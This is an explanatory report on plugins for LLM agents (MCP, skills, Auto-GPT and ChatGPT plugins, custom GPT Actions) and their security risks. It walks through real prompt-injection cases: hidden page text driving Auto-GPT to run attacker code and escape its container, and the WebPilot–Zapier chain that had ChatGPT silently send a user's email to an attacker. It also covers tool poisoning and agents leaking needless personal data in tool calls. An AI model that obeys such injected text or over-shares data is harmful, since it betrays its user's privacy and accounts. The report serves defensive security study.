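# Plugins for LLM agents and their security risks: web access, data collection and multimodal tools

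## How plugins extend an agent, and where the risks enter

A large language model takes in text (and, in many current models, images or sound) and produces text. It needs other software to open a web page, search a mailbox or delete a file. An *agent* is a language model that such software runs in a loop, so that the model can request an action and then continue with the result. The *host* is the application that runs the model and carries out its requests, such as ChatGPT or the coding program Claude Code. A *plugin* is any add-on that gives an agent new abilities. Most plugins do so by offering *tools*, each a single function presented to the model as a name, a description and a list of parameters.

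Plugins also change who can influence the agent. A chatbot without them works from text that its user and developer wrote, but an agent with plugins also reads web pages, emails, documents and the plugin author's wording. It reads these while it has the user's access to files and accounts.

### The agent loop

Many hosts reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting agents to outside programs. An *MCP server* is a program that offers tools and data through this protocol, and it may run on a remote machine or on the user's own. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), a chapter of the official specification, shows the whole loop with one harmless tool that reports the weather.

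The host gets a list of available tools from the server and copies it into the model's *context*, the text from which the model produces its next output. In Model Context Protocol's tutorial code for developers, the host sends each tool's name, description and parameter list to the model in the same request as the user's question. Suppose the user asks about the weather in New York. The model cannot contact the weather service, so it outputs a structured call, which names the tool and gives its parameters in a fixed format. The host recognises the call and passes it to the server, then adds the result to the context and runs the model again. If the model requests another call, the cycle repeats until the model answers the user or the host stops it.

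| Step | What passes | Who writes it |
|---|---|---|
| Listing | The name `get_weather`, the description "Get current weather information for a location", and one required text parameter, `location` | The server's author |
| Call | `get_weather`, with `location` set to "New York" | The model |
| Result | A line of text: 72°F and partly cloudy | The server, from whatever source it consults |
| Answer | A reply to the user | The model |

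The user writes none of these four pieces of text, and two of them come from outside the host. For that reason the Model Context Protocol specification recommends that a human should always be able to refuse a call. This recommendation is not binding, because in technical standards "should" marks advice and "must" marks a requirement. Under the specification, servers must check their inputs, control access, limit the rate of calls and clean their outputs. Hosts, by contrast, should ask the user to confirm sensitive operations, show the user what a call contains before sending it, and check results before the model receives them. In an attack the server may be hostile and ignore its requirements, and the measures that would then protect the user are optional for hosts.

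A server may also change its list of tools at any time. It can notify the host, which then fetches the new list. The tool description in the model's context may therefore differ from the one the user originally reviewed.

### Where MCP came from and how far it has spread

Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, released MCP in November 2024. Its announcement, *Model Context Protocol*, credits David Soria Parra and Justin Spahr-Summers with creating it. MCP was meant to reduce duplicated work. If *M* applications each need to reach *N* tools, developers may have to write up to *M* × *N* separate connectors. With a shared protocol, each application and each tool needs only one implementation, for a total of *M* + *N*. Ten applications and fifty tools would need 60 implementations instead of up to 500 connectors. The first ready-made servers covered Google Drive, Slack, GitHub,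 Git, the Postgres database and Puppeteer, a program that controls a web browser.

In December 2025 Anthropic gave the protocol to the Agentic AI Foundation, a fund it had founded with OpenAI and the payments company Block under the non-profit Linux Foundation. Anthropic left the existing maintainers in charge of technical decisions, as it announced in *Donating the Model Context Protocol and establishing the Agentic AI Foundation*, and Soria Parra was still a lead maintainer a year later. By then more than 2,500 people had contributed to the project, according to Soria Parra and Delimarsky's *Two Years of MCP Builders* (2026).

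Adoption has been fast. At the time of the donation, Anthropic reported more than 10,000 active public servers, over 97 million monthly downloads of the protocol's development kits, and support in ChatGPT, Gemini, Microsoft Copilot and the code editors Cursor and Visual Studio Code. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) put monthly downloads above 400 million, while the maintainers' release notice from the same day (Model Context Protocol, 2026) put them close to half a billion. Between Anthropic's two announcements, Claude's directory of connectors grew from about 75 to over 950. Agentic AI Foundation's *MCP Usage Surged as the Protocol Went Stateless* (2026) reports that ChatGPT users' MCP calls in August 2026 were at 98 times their January level.

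These numbers all come from organisations that run or promote the protocol. Automated build systems account for many software downloads, so the download figures don't show how many users there are, and the ratio of 98 doesn't give the actual volume. There has also been some movement away from MCP. *Le Model Context Protocol (MCP), utilisé pour les communications entre agents IA*, an article on the French developer site Developpez, reports that Perplexity's technical director, Denis Yarats, announced in March 2026 that his company was dropping MCP internally in favour of ordinary web interfaces. Cloudflare, a network company, published a critique of MCP's architecture the same month, but supported the protocol's July revision from the first day.

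That revision made the protocol stateless, so each request carries all the information a server needs to handle it. It also tightened the authorisation checks, which determine who may connect to a server and with what credentials. Neither change affects what a model does with the text that an authorised server sends back.

### The forms of plugin

An MCP server is one of several forms a plugin can take. An *API plugin* describes a company's existing web service in a manifest, a file that lists the permitted operations and their parameters. OpenAI's ChatGPT plugins of 2023 worked this way. A *skill* is a folder with an instruction file, SKILL.md, and optional scripts. The agent loads the skill when a task needs it. Anthropic introduced skills in October 2025. A browser extension puts the agent inside the user's web browser. Some hosts also accept a *bundle* that installs skills, MCP servers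 and hooks together. A *hook* is a command that the host runs at a set moment, such as the start of every session, without the model deciding to run it.

| Form | Where the code runs | Whose permissions it uses | What it adds to the context |
|---|---|---|---|
| API plugin with a manifest | The provider's server | Whatever account access the user grants, within the operations in the manifest | Descriptions from the manifest; replies from the service |
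| Remote MCP server | The operator's server | Whatever account access the user grants | Tool names, descriptions and parameters; results |
| Local MCP server | The user's machine | The user's own rights on that machine | The same as a remote server |
| Skill | The user's machine, or a sandbox if the host provides one | The user's own rights, unless the sandbox narrows them | A short summary at first, then the full instruction file |
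| Browser extension | The user's browser | Access to the sites the user allows, including those where the user is logged in | Page text and often screenshots |
| Bundle | The user's machine, plus any remote server that it registers | The user's own rights | Skill files, stored prompts and tool descriptions |

Two papers that compare these mechanisms differ slightly on MCP. *Do Not Mention This to the User* (Liu, Chen et al., 2026) treats MCP code as running on separately administered servers, in contrast to skills, which run locally. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (Li, Wu et al., 2026) points out that MCP servers can also run on the user's machine with the user's level of access. The second account is more useful because local and remote servers carry different risks. A local server can reach the user's files, but the user can at least inspect the program. A remote server has no direct access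 to the user's machine, but the user can't inspect its code, and its operator can change that code without the user installing anything.

Li and colleagues trace a decline in built-in protection from API plugins through MCP to skills. A ChatGPT plugin could do only what its manifest declared, and OpenAI reviewed each one before publication. MCP kept typed parameters but dropped compulsory review. Skills dropped the typed interface as well. In the paper's example, a skill for PDF files has a header with a name and a one-line description, followed by plain-English instructions for the agent to run a script from the same folder. The format does not require the author to declare which files or network addresses the skill needs. A host may confine the skill to a sandbox, but without that declaration neither the user nor an auditor can judge whether the sandbox is tight enough.

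Li and colleagues base their ratings on an analysis of designs rather than a count of attacks, and they are perhaps generous to the older form. A manifest limited which operations a plugin could perform, but the service's replies still reached the model as text, next to the user's request. Their comparison shows that the format alone does not determine the risk. The same skill runs in a sandbox when a developer uses it through Claude's API, but runs with the user's full permissions by default in Claude Code, which has since added optional isolation.

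Installing a bundle exposes the user to all of these risks at once. Red Hat, an enterprise software company that sells supply-chain security products, describes the risks for Claude Code in *Securing Claude Code plug-ins*, an August 2026 guide by Benjamin Kapner. Hooks and scripts in a bundle can access everything the user can, including passwords and keys stored in the terminal's settings. Once the user has agreed to the installation, a skill can invoke a command, which can call a script, which can contact an MCP server, without the user approving each step.

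### What plugins make possible

On web platforms, plugins let an agent act as well as read. The MCP specification gives the example of a shop where one tool creates a basket and returns an identifier, and a second tool uses that identifier to add an item. The model passes the identifier from one call to the next, so a series of small calls results in a purchase. Servers for GitHub and Slack let agents publish code and send messages in the same way. If a site has no such interface, an agent can use the browser as a person would.

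Much of the everyday use of plugins is for gathering data. The first Model Context Protocol (MCP) servers connected agents to document stores and databases, and later ones cover records such as Zoom meetings. Honeycomb, which makes software-monitoring tools, states in the July MCP release that agents now make nearly 20% of its monthly interactive queries. This is a supplier's own figure, but it gives some idea of how routine the practice has become. Plugins appeal to users because the agent can draw on several private sources to answer one question. This also puts material from all of those sources in one context, alongside anything the agent has fetched from the public web.

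Plugins also let agents work with images, screens and sound. An MCP result can contain encoded images or audio as well as text, and a host can pass these to a model that can interpret them. When an agent operates a computer, the model receives a screenshot and returns a click or a keystroke. The newsletter article *Direct Access* describes a server built into the Unreal Engine 5.8 game editor, released in June 2026, and one for the audio program REAPER that offered 172 tools by October. Such tools let an agent edit a scene or a recording inside the application.

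### Three risks

OWASP, a non-profit known for its lists of common software flaws, published a Top 10 for Agentic Applications in December 2025. The first four entries cover the risks that plugins bring. The names below come from TechRepublic's summary, *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List*. In OWASP's press release (2025), the first entry is named "Agent Behavior Hijacking" instead.

*Indirect prompt injection* means planting instructions in content that the agent reads, which the model then follows as if the user had given them. OWASP calls the outcome Agent Goal Hijack (ASI01). Liu and colleagues credit Greshake and colleagues with demonstrating the technique through tool outputs. It works because instructions and data share one context. Hosts label the parts of the context, and developers train models to give the user's words more weight than a tool's output, but no separate mechanism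 enforces this learned tendency. Databases once had a comparable weakness, which programmers largely closed by sending commands and data through separate channels. A model has no such separation because it reads everything as one sequence. The planted text can sit in a web page, an email, an image or a tool's own description. Researchers call the last variant tool poisoning.

Even the weather tool could enable such an attack. If the same agent can read the user's mail, someone could add a sentence to the forecast telling the model to include a line from the inbox in its next weather query. The `location` parameter accepts any text, so the call would pass a check on data types and send the line to the server's operator. This is *exfiltration*, sending private data to a party who should not have it. The MCP specification recommends showing users the contents of each call to guard against this,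 but that depends on users reading what they approve.

The second risk is excess permission. An agent usually acts with the user's rights, which are nearly always wider than the task requires. The weather tool needs no private data, yet as a local server it runs under the user's account and could open any file the user can. OWASP covers this risk in two entries. Identity and Privilege Abuse (ASI03) concerns credentials and access that agents inherit and then reuse, extend or leak. Tool Misuse and Exploitation (ASI02) concerns legitimate tools that agents use in harmful ways, and TechRepublic's summary names excessive privilege and poisoned input as causes. If an injection succeeds, the agent's permissions limit how much damage it can do.

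Developers can narrow those rights. A Model Context Protocol (MCP) server can offer only the tools that a user's authorisation covers, and it can pause during a call to ask for confirmation. Supabase, which hosts databases, plans to ask for confirmation this way before queries that would delete data. Identifiers such as the shop's basket number also need protection. The MCP specification recommends that servers with user accounts check the caller's rights on every call. On a server without accounts, the identifier alone grants access, and it is stored as ordinary text in the model's context, where an injection could extract it.

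A *supply-chain attack* delivers harm through a component that the victim installed and trusted. OWASP lists it as Agentic Supply Chain Vulnerabilities (ASI04). Other people write and update the plugin, so the user depends on their honesty and the security of their accounts. An author may publish a malicious skill from the start, or an intruder may later alter a safe plugin. Pinning, which uses a cryptographic hash to fix an installed component to one reviewed version, protects against altered files. It offers much less protection against a remote MCP server. Red Hat notes that the operator can change what the server returns without changing the plugin's published code, so no reviewer sees the change.

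The supply chain can also carry an injection, since a skill file consists of instructions by design. Red Hat somewhat overstates the problem when it calls this the one part of a bundle with no automated defence. It argues that a few harmful lines blend into a long and otherwise useful file, and that tools that scan code cannot assess prose. But Liu and colleagues used a language model to screen skill files for hidden or manipulative instructions, then ran the suspicious skills in isolated containers to observe their behaviour. Two of the researchers still had to manually review every skill flagged in the containers.

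## The first plugin systems: Auto-GPT and ChatGPT, 2023 to 2024

All three risks were present in the plugin systems of 2023, more than a year before MCP. Auto-GPT was an open-source program that ran on the user's machine and loaded plugins as Python code, while ChatGPT plugins ran on their developers' servers. Neither system survives in its original form, but both let researchers test early on what happens when an agent with a user's permissions reads text written by a stranger.

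### Auto-GPT and its Python plugins

Auto-GPT used a model, usually GPT-4 or GPT-3.5, to split a broad goal, such as building a news site, into smaller tasks and work through them. The model had to reply in a fixed format, giving its reasoning in plain language and then the next *command* (Auto-GPT's term for a tool) with its arguments. Positive Security's *Hacking Auto-GPT and escaping its docker container* (2023) lists the 20 commands that version 0.4.2 offered by default, including web search, page reading, file writing and running Python code.

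Plugins added commands to Auto-GPT's built-in list. A user downloaded a plugin as a package of Python code, installed any other packages it needed and enabled the plugin in a settings file. The model could then request the plugin's commands in the same way as the built-in ones, and Auto-GPT ran the plugin's code for each request.

SourcePulse's summary of the project's plugin collection, *Auto-GPT-Plugins by Significant-Gravitas*, shows that the official catalogue already covered web platforms, data collection and images. The Twitter, email and Telegram plugins let the agent read and send messages. Other plugins let it search Bing, news and Wikipedia, and SceneX let it interpret images. Outside developers added plugins for Reddit, Discord and share trading.

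The plugin page in Auto-GPT's documentation opens with a warning that users should review every plugin's code thoroughly, because "plugins can execute any Python code", including code that steals their API keys. (An API key is a secret string that identifies a paying customer to an online service.) Even a plugin for searching Wikipedia could therefore have copied the API key the user needed for GPT-4. Users could switch each plugin on or off in the settings file, but they had to judge from the source code whether it was safe.

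The project later replaced plugins with *blocks*. On the current AutoGPT platform, a user builds an agent by connecting blocks, each of which performs one step and has defined inputs and outputs. This makes the flow of data easier to follow than in the old loop, where the model could call any enabled command at any point. However, someone still has to check each block's code.

### From a web page to code on the user's machine

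In June 2023 the security firm Positive Security showed that an attacker could take over Auto-GPT without any plugin. In the demonstration, a user asked the agent to summarise a web page that the attacker controlled. The page looked ordinary to human visitors but contained instructions for the model in size-zero text. Auto-GPT read the hidden text, and the model responded with commands that wrote and ran the attacker's Python program.

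Auto-GPT's design made the attack harder than this outline suggests. The command for reading pages first had a model summarise the page, and only the summary reached the main loop. Exact program code rarely survived the summary. Positive Security found two ways around this obstacle:

- The command added the text of the page's first five links to the summary word for word, so an attacker could place the instructions in a link.
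- A separate injection could target the summarising model. Text that imitated Auto-GPT's own summary request, repeated several times, led the model to copy a chosen passage exactly.

The second method matters for later defences because a model that filters untrusted text has to read it, and an attacker can try to manipulate that model too.

Once the attacker's exact wording reached GPT-4, plain instructions worked better than a cover story. GPT-4 sometimes objected to the attacker's code. It rewrote one program that used a Python function with a bad reputation for running untrusted text, but accepted another that did the same thing in a different way. The researchers concluded that the model had learned to avoid that function without understanding why the situation was dangerous. After about a day of refining the attack, they put its success rate above 90%, but they don't give the number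 of trials.

As a safeguard, Auto-GPT asked the user by default to approve every command. But the user could approve several future steps at once, and in the demonstration the user did so after reading a harmless three-step plan. The injected instructions then changed the steps that this approval covered. In "continuous mode" Auto-GPT did not ask for approval at all. The researchers also found that a model's output could contain control codes for the text console. An attacker might have used these to forge system messages asking for approval, but the researchers only managed to turn some of the text green.

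Another flaw let the attacker's program escape from its container, an isolated environment meant to keep it away from the rest of the machine. If the user had built the container from the project's files, the program could change the container's configuration file and then shut Auto-GPT down. When the user next started Auto-GPT, the new configuration gave the program access to the whole machine. For users who ran Auto-GPT outside a container, a related flaw in versions 0.4.1 and 0.4.2 let an attacker overwrite parts of Auto-GPT itself.

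Positive Security reported its first findings on 14 June 2023, and Auto-GPT version 0.4.3, released on 28 June, fixed the forged console messages and both escape routes. The public vulnerability record for the container escape, GCVE's *CVE-2023-37273*, lists no known exploitation. But the prompt injection itself affected every version, and the developers could not patch it because Auto-GPT depended on each command's output to influence what it did next. It could not simply keep untrusted text away from the model that chose its actions.

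Positive Security also pointed out that plugins for email and other messages would give attackers more ways to reach the agent. An attacker who uses a web page has to wait for the agent to visit it, but anyone who knows the user's address can send text to an agent with an email plugin.

### How a ChatGPT plugin worked

OpenAI introduced ChatGPT plugins in March 2023. *LLM Platform Security* (Iqbal, Kohno and Roesner, 2023) explains their structure using the plugin of Kayak, a travel search site. Its manifest file contained a name, contact details, a login method and two descriptions of what the plugin did, one for users and one for the model. A second file, the API description, listed the operations on Kayak's server, each with a short summary and a list of parameters, such as the departure point for a flight search.

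When a user enabled the plugin, ChatGPT added the plugin's description for the model and its list of operations to the context. Calls then followed the agent loop described earlier, and Kayak's server returned the results. A request could include details the user had not typed, such as their country and state.

Plugins that worked with private data also needed a link to the user's account. They typically used OAuth, a standard that lets people give one service access to their account at another without sharing a password. Aviad Carmel of Salt Security, an API security company, describes the process in *Security Flaws within ChatGPT Ecosystem Allowed Access to Accounts On Third-Party Websites* (2024). ChatGPT sent the user to the plugin's website to approve the connection. The website then sent the user's browser back to ChatGPT with a secret code, which ChatGPT used to act on the user's behalf.

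OpenAI required plugins to ask for confirmation before changing a user's data and to communicate only through their own main web domain. It also said it would remove plugins that changed after review. Iqbal and colleagues considered these rules a step in the right direction but insufficient, and cite reports that OpenAI did not fully enforce them. A plugin's code stayed on the developer's server, so its behaviour could change without a new review, as with a remote MCP server.

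### The WebPilot and Zapier chain

In May 2023 the security researcher Johann Rehberger showed how an attacker could combine two plugins to leak a user's email. He had already noticed that text on a web page could make ChatGPT search for flights through Expedia's plugin without the user asking. That did little more than waste time. For a more serious test, he chose the plugin from Zapier, an automation service, because it could read a user's email, Google Drive files and Slack messages once the user had linked those accounts.

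The other plugin was WebPilot, which fetched web pages. Rehberger describes the attack in Embrace The Red's *ChatGPT Plugin Exploit Explained*, a post on his blog. It ran in this order:

1. The attacker placed instructions for the model on a web page.
2. The user asked ChatGPT to visit the page. WebPilot fetched it and returned the text, including the instructions.
3. The model followed the instructions and called Zapier, which returned the user's latest email.
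4. The model summarised the email in 20 words and converted the summary into characters that can form part of a web address.
5. It added the summary to the address of a server that the attacker controlled and asked WebPilot to open the result.
6. WebPilot sent the request, and the attacker's server received the summary as part of the address.

The hidden instructions also directed the model to print almost nothing and not to ask for permission. Anyone able to add text to the page, not only its owner, could have planted the same instructions. Willison (2023), in *Let ChatGPT visit a website and have your email stolen*, called the attack the first working demonstration he had seen of prompt injection stealing private data through ChatGPT plugins.

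The harm came from the model, which passed instructions from WebPilot to Zapier and private data back. Neither plugin malfunctioned. WebPilot opened two addresses at ChatGPT's request but had no access to the mailbox. Zapier read an email, as the user had authorised it to do, but could not detect that the request came from a stranger's web page. Security researchers call this a *confused deputy*, a program with legitimate authority that an outsider tricks into misusing it. Rehberger named this version *cross plugin request forgery*, after a similar attack in which a web page makes a visitor's browser send commands to another site.

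Zapier responded by requiring confirmation from the logged-in user. In *How to avoid Cross Plugin Request Forgery?*, Saif, a plugin developer, describes how users had to go to Zapier's own website and approve each request. Approval outside the chat mattered because injected instructions could have made the model open a confirmation link shown in the chat. A web page could still manipulate the model, but Zapier would not release the email until the user approved the request somewhere the model could not act. Saif complained that the extra step made the plugin worse to use and asked whether other developers had found a compromise.

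The fix protected only Zapier's users. OpenAI later published a policy of rejecting plugins that acted without user confirmation, but Rehberger doubted that reviewers enforced it. In Embrace The Red's *Plugin Vulnerabilities*, he counted 445 approved plugins, of which 51 used OAuth and so probably had access to private accounts. He tested a few of these and found more with the same weakness, including Chat with Code, which connected ChatGPT to GitHub. In his demonstration, text on a web page made ChatGPT use this plugin to make all of a user's private code repositories public.

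OpenAI removed the Chat with Code plugin from its store after a user reported on Reddit that ChatGPT had created a GitHub issue without being asked, apparently by accident. Embrace The Red's *OpenAI Removes the "Chat with Code" Plugin From Store* reports that OpenAI cited the lack of a confirmation step. The blog post also points out that requiring confirmation only for changes to data leaves a gap. An agent can read private data and then send it elsewhere, whereas in the older browser attack the attacker can usually make the browser send a command but can't read the reply. Rehberger's email attack changed nothing in the user's account, so such a requirement would not have stopped it.

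### A survey of the plugin store

Rehberger tested a handful of plugins, while Iqbal and colleagues studied 268 that the store listed on 6 June 2023 and a few added later. They listed possible attacks from earlier research on websites, phone apps and connected devices, and added others by considering what each party could do to the rest. They then downloaded the plugins' manifests and API descriptions and read them by hand. When a plugin looked capable of one of the attacks, they installed it and tried the relevant function. They revised the list based on the results.

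The finished taxonomy groups attacks by whether they involve plugins and users, plugins and the platform (ChatGPT), or two plugins. Within each group, it lists attackers' goals and the methods that could achieve them. The table shows the goals for which the researchers found the most plugins, and two rarer goals that illustrate different risks. A plugin may appear in several rows.

| Parties | Possible goal | Plugins with the potential | Example |
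|---|---|---|---|
| Plugin and user | Manipulate the user | 37 | Recommendations that favour the plugin's owner (a method from the taxonomy) |
| Plugin and user | Collect the user's data | 35 | PDF Exporter received whole conversations |
| Plugin and user | Take over an account | 27 | Two developers offered identical copies of the Upskillr plugin |
| Plugin and user | Take over the user's machine | 2 | ChatSSHPlug asked for a server password or private key |
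| Plugin and platform | Control the ChatGPT session | 6 | AMZPRO changed the language of ChatGPT's replies |
| Plugin and plugin | Capture requests on a topic | 14 | Expedia claimed all travel questions |
| Plugin and plugin | Capture another plugin's requests | 12 | Jio received requests meant for the shop Tira |

Several of these examples depend on the descriptions that plugin developers wrote for the model. AMZPRO helped Amazon sellers write product listings, and its description included an instruction to reply in English. With the plugin enabled, ChatGPT answered an Urdu request in English without calling the plugin. The effect was fairly harmless, but it showed that a description could control a whole session just by being in the context. Researchers later called this mechanism tool poisoning.

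Expedia wrote in its plugin description, partly in capital letters, that the plugin should handle any travel question. When the researchers installed it alongside plugins from Trip.com and Klook, ChatGPT sent their travel questions to Expedia without asking which service they preferred. An ordinary program selects a function by its exact name, but ChatGPT had to choose between descriptions that competing companies had written much like advertisements, so a company could gain customers by writing more forcefully.

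PDF Exporter shows how hard it can be to separate a privacy risk from normal use. The plugin turned a conversation into a PDF, so it needed the conversation's text. In the researchers' test, that text included login credentials, and ChatGPT sent them to the plugin's server along with the rest of the conversation. According to its privacy policy, the plugin did not collect, store or share personal information, but the researchers found nothing in its API description that would filter such information out.

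The counts measure what plugins could do and do not show that any developer meant harm. Iqbal and colleagues explain that bugs, careless privacy practices, vague interfaces or platform limits could have produced the same behaviour. Upskillr's copy on the second developer's server did not respond, and the researchers could not establish whether it was malicious. The counts also come from manual judgement at one point in time. They are better evidence of how many opportunities for abuse the system left than of how often anyone exploited them.

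OpenAI thanked the researchers for their report but said the issues posed no security risk to its platform. The researchers disagreed and argued that users and plugin developers were at risk as well. At least one plugin developer told them that it had also reported a problem that only OpenAI could fix, and that OpenAI had not fixed it.

They recommended, among other measures, that platforms host the plugins' code so that reviewers could inspect each update. They also proposed permission controls like those on phones and a separate sandbox for each plugin, with fixed rules for passing information between sandboxes. In ChatGPT, all enabled plugins shared one conversation, which had made the WebPilot and Zapier chain possible. IsolateGPT, a later research design, develops the sandbox idea.

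### Flaws in linking accounts

Salt Security began its research in mid-2023 and published it in March 2024. Its attacks exploited the exchange of secret codes between ChatGPT, a plugin's website and the user's browser, and did not need to manipulate the model. Carmel describes three flaws.

The first vulnerability was in ChatGPT itself. When a browser returned from a plugin's website with a code, ChatGPT did not properly check that the same user had started the installation. OAuth lets a service check this by creating a random value at the start and verifying it at the end, but ChatGPT's value was predictable. An attacker could complete the first half of an installation and send the resulting link to a victim. The link led to OpenAI's real website, and clicking it installed the attacker's plugin in the victim's account. ChatGPT might then have forwarded the victim's messages to that plugin.

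The second flaw was in PluginLab, a toolkit that developers had used to build dozens of plugins. Its server issued account codes without checking who requested them. An attacker needed only the victim's member ID, which anyone could calculate from the victim's email address. The code let the attacker connect to the victim's plugin account without the victim clicking anything. Carmel demonstrated this with AskTheCode, a plugin that answered questions about GitHub projects, by reading a file from a test victim's private repository.

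Several plugins, including one from Kesem AI, had the third flaw. They did not check the address to which they sent the code after the user logged in. An attacker could alter the address in a login link so that the code went to the attacker's server instead of ChatGPT. Some other plugins checked only the domain, but every plugin's return address was on OpenAI's domain, so an attacker could still direct the code to a malicious plugin there.

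Salt Security reported the first flaw to OpenAI in July 2023 and the other two to PluginLab and Kesem AI that September. All three companies had fixed their software by late February 2024, before Carmel's article appeared. Salt Security (2024) said in its press release that it had found no evidence of real attacks, and PluginLab reported the same after its own investigation. Salt Security had a commercial interest in publicising such problems, but the fixes and PluginLab's reply support its technical findings.

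These were ordinary web security mistakes with known fixes, and the companies could repair them completely. The plugin system made the consequences worse because a stolen code could give an attacker access to a GitHub account, and one faulty toolkit exposed the users of every plugin built with it. Carmel also criticised OpenAI's instructions for developers, which explained how to set up account links but did not stress the need to check return addresses.

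### What replaced ChatGPT plugins

OpenAI ended the plugin beta soon afterwards. According to *Plugin Store and New Chats With Plugins*, a notice on OpenAI's developer forum, users could no longer install plugins or start new conversations with them from 19 March 2024, and could continue existing plugin conversations only until 9 April. OpenAI replaced plugins with custom GPTs, versions of ChatGPT that users could configure and publish, which connected to outside services through a feature called Actions. Techopedia's *The End of ChatGPT Plugins* quotes OpenAI's claim that GPTs matched all the features of plugins.

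Actions kept much of the old structure, as Iqbal and colleagues note in a later revision of their paper. Salt Security said in a press release that GPTs posed similar risks to plugins. On the same day, Salt Security's Carmel praised GPTs as a significant improvement because ChatGPT now warned users whenever it sent data to an outside company. Both assessments can be true, since a warning gives the user a chance to stop a request but does not prevent an injection from causing it.

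OpenAI is now retiring custom GPTs too, with a standard retirement date of 11 December 2026 for the affected Enterprise workspaces. Meanwhile, it introduced *apps*, which connect ChatGPT to outside services, and in July 2026 it turned its app directory into a Plugin Directory, bringing back the old name. That date comes from *What Happened to ChatGPT Plugins?* by Timms (2026), whose company sells an MCP server for shared mailboxes.

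The new plugins are more like the bundles described earlier than the plugins of 2023. They can combine skills with apps, including apps built on MCP servers. OpenAI's *Plugins in ChatGPT* explains that installing a plugin does not by itself give it access to an account, because the user must separately authorise each app that needs a login. Timms adds that ChatGPT now offers approval settings that range from asking every time to never asking. ChatGPT therefore now provides the confirmation step that Zapier had to build for itself in 2023.

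## What plugins collect: custom GPT Actions and the postmark-mcp package

A plugin's operator receives data whenever the model calls one of its tools, and the amount depends largely on the parameters the operator listed. PDF Exporter received login credentials in conversations that users sent it during normal use, without the hostile web page or account-linking flaw that most attacks on the first ChatGPT plugins needed.

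### How a tool's parameters draw on the conversation

Actions, the tools of custom GPTs, follow the agent loop described earlier. *An Empirical Study on the Security Vulnerabilities of GPTs* (2025) explains that the developer's schema lists the parameters of each request and the model supplies the values. The model takes these values from its context, which may include earlier messages, saved profile details and the results of other tools, so the user never fills in a form.

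In this invented example, a user named Maria Keller first asks an agent to help with a letter to her landlord, which includes her phone number. She then asks for an Italian restaurant in Leeds for six people on Friday at 7 pm. The dinner is for her mother's 70th birthday, and her mother needs low-salt food because of kidney disease. The table shows what two versions of a restaurant-search tool might transmit.

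| Parameter | Version with two parameters | Version with eight parameters |
|---|---|---|
| `city` | Leeds | Leeds |
| `cuisine` | Italian | Italian |
| `date_time` | Not sent | Friday, 7 pm |
| `party_size` | Not sent | 6 |
| `dietary_needs` | Not sent | Low salt, kidney disease |
| `customer_name` | Not sent | Maria Keller |
| `phone` | Not sent | The number from the letter |
| `context` | Not sent | A summary that may mention the birthday and the landlord |

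Both versions could return the same list of restaurants. The date and party size would help the service find free tables. The request for low-salt food is also useful, but the diagnosis is not. The name and phone number matter only if Maria makes a booking. The `context` field has no clear limit.

Tests suggest that models often fill in unnecessary fields instead of leaving them empty. The security company HiddenLayer found that a parameter's name alone could make a model supply matching data, including the conversation history and earlier tool results, even if the tool's code never used that parameter.

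Short parameter lists can leak private details too. In *ToolMinimize*, Li and Xu (2026) gave 20 everyday tasks to GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.3. One weather request contained a full street address and a note about a cardiology appointment, although the service needed only the city. Depending on the model, 81% to 88% of tool calls contained at least one unnecessary sensitive detail. When the researchers told the models to minimise such data, the share fell to 36% for GPT-4o and 50% for Claude, but only to 76% for Llama.

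Those models are now old and 20 tasks is a small sample, but newer models behave similarly. In *ArguShield*, Fu and Fu (2026) tested DeepSeek-V4-Flash, GLM-5.1, Kimi-K2.7-Code and Qwen3.7-Plus on 120 invented tasks in travel, shopping and healthcare. They marked which values a tool needed, which required the user's consent and which the agent should withhold. Without protection, the models sent roughly four-fifths of the values in the last two groups. In another test, using tool definitions from 26 real MCP servers, at least one such value leaked in 92% of tasks. Those tasks all succeeded, so the user would have seen no sign of a problem.

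A privacy instruction worked better here than in Li and Xu's test. It cut the leaked share to 8% or less, but task completion fell from at least 93% to between 48% and 87%, probably because the models left out details that the tools needed.

Both teams propose software that checks each call before it leaves the host. Li and Xu's program rewrites values, for example by reducing a street address to a city. Fu and Fu's program checks where each value came from, whether the task needs it and whether the recipient should have it. It then sends the value, asks the user or removes it. Fu and Fu's program reduced improper disclosure to 9% on standard tasks and 6% on high-risk ones, with about 97% of tasks completed. However, a simulated user approved every request for consent, and real users may misunderstand or tire of the requests. The leak rates in both studies also depend on the researchers'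 judgement of what was necessary.

### What custom GPTs asked for

The largest study of this kind of collection is *An In-Depth Investigation of Data Collection in LLM App Ecosystems* (Wu, Jaff and colleagues, 2024), which first circulated as *Data Exposure from LLM Apps*. In May 2024 the researchers gathered links to custom GPTs from 13 catalogues, including OpenAI's own store. They used the identifiers in those links to download the manifests of about 119,000 GPTs from OpenAI. Only 4.6% of the GPTs used Actions, but those GPTs contained 4,592 different Actions.

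The researchers analysed the 40,261 descriptions that developers had written for the data their Actions received, but did not run the Actions. Developers worded these descriptions very differently. For a location, one might write "city, state" and another might describe a municipality in French. Three people labelled 1,000 descriptions, starting from the data types that Android uses for phone apps. GPT-4o then classified the rest, using the five most similar labelled examples as a guide for each. After the researchers added types for descriptions that did not fit, the scheme had 145 data types in 24 categories. In a manual check of 2,013 descriptions, GPT-4o had chosen the right type for about 92%.

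About half of the Actions collected five or more data items, and a fifth collected ten or more. The table lists some of the data types.

| Data type | Share of GPTs with Actions that collected it |
|---|---|
| Search queries | 46.5% |
| Web addresses | 25.6% |
| Email addresses | 6.5% |
| API keys | 6.1% |
| Text messages | 4.1% |
| Emails | 3.4% |
| GPS coordinates | 2.3% |
| Passwords | 0.7% |

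OpenAI prohibited Actions from collecting passwords and API keys, yet 9.1% of GPTs with Actions, or about 0.4% of all GPTs in the sample, collected security credentials. Many of these Actions used the credentials to sign in to a service for the user. But a task manager called Cax TaskPal asked for a username and password and claimed to need them for OAuth, which normally makes sharing a password unnecessary.

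Third parties supplied 82.9% of the Actions. Wu and colleagues counted an Action as third-party if its web domain differed from the GPT's. These Actions collected only 6% more data items on average than the GPT makers' own. More importantly, a user who chose one GPT could be sending data to a company they had never heard of.

Healthy Chef, a GPT that suggested recipes, is a real counterpart to the restaurant example. One of its Actions, from the recipe service Spoonacular, received the user's ingredients and dietary preferences. The other, from the advertising service Adzedek, received the entire query, including health details not needed to find a recipe. Another advertising Action, AdIntelli, appeared in 3.5% of GPTs with Actions. It collected keywords from the conversation and the GPT's name and description, which could let its operator track a user from one GPT to another.

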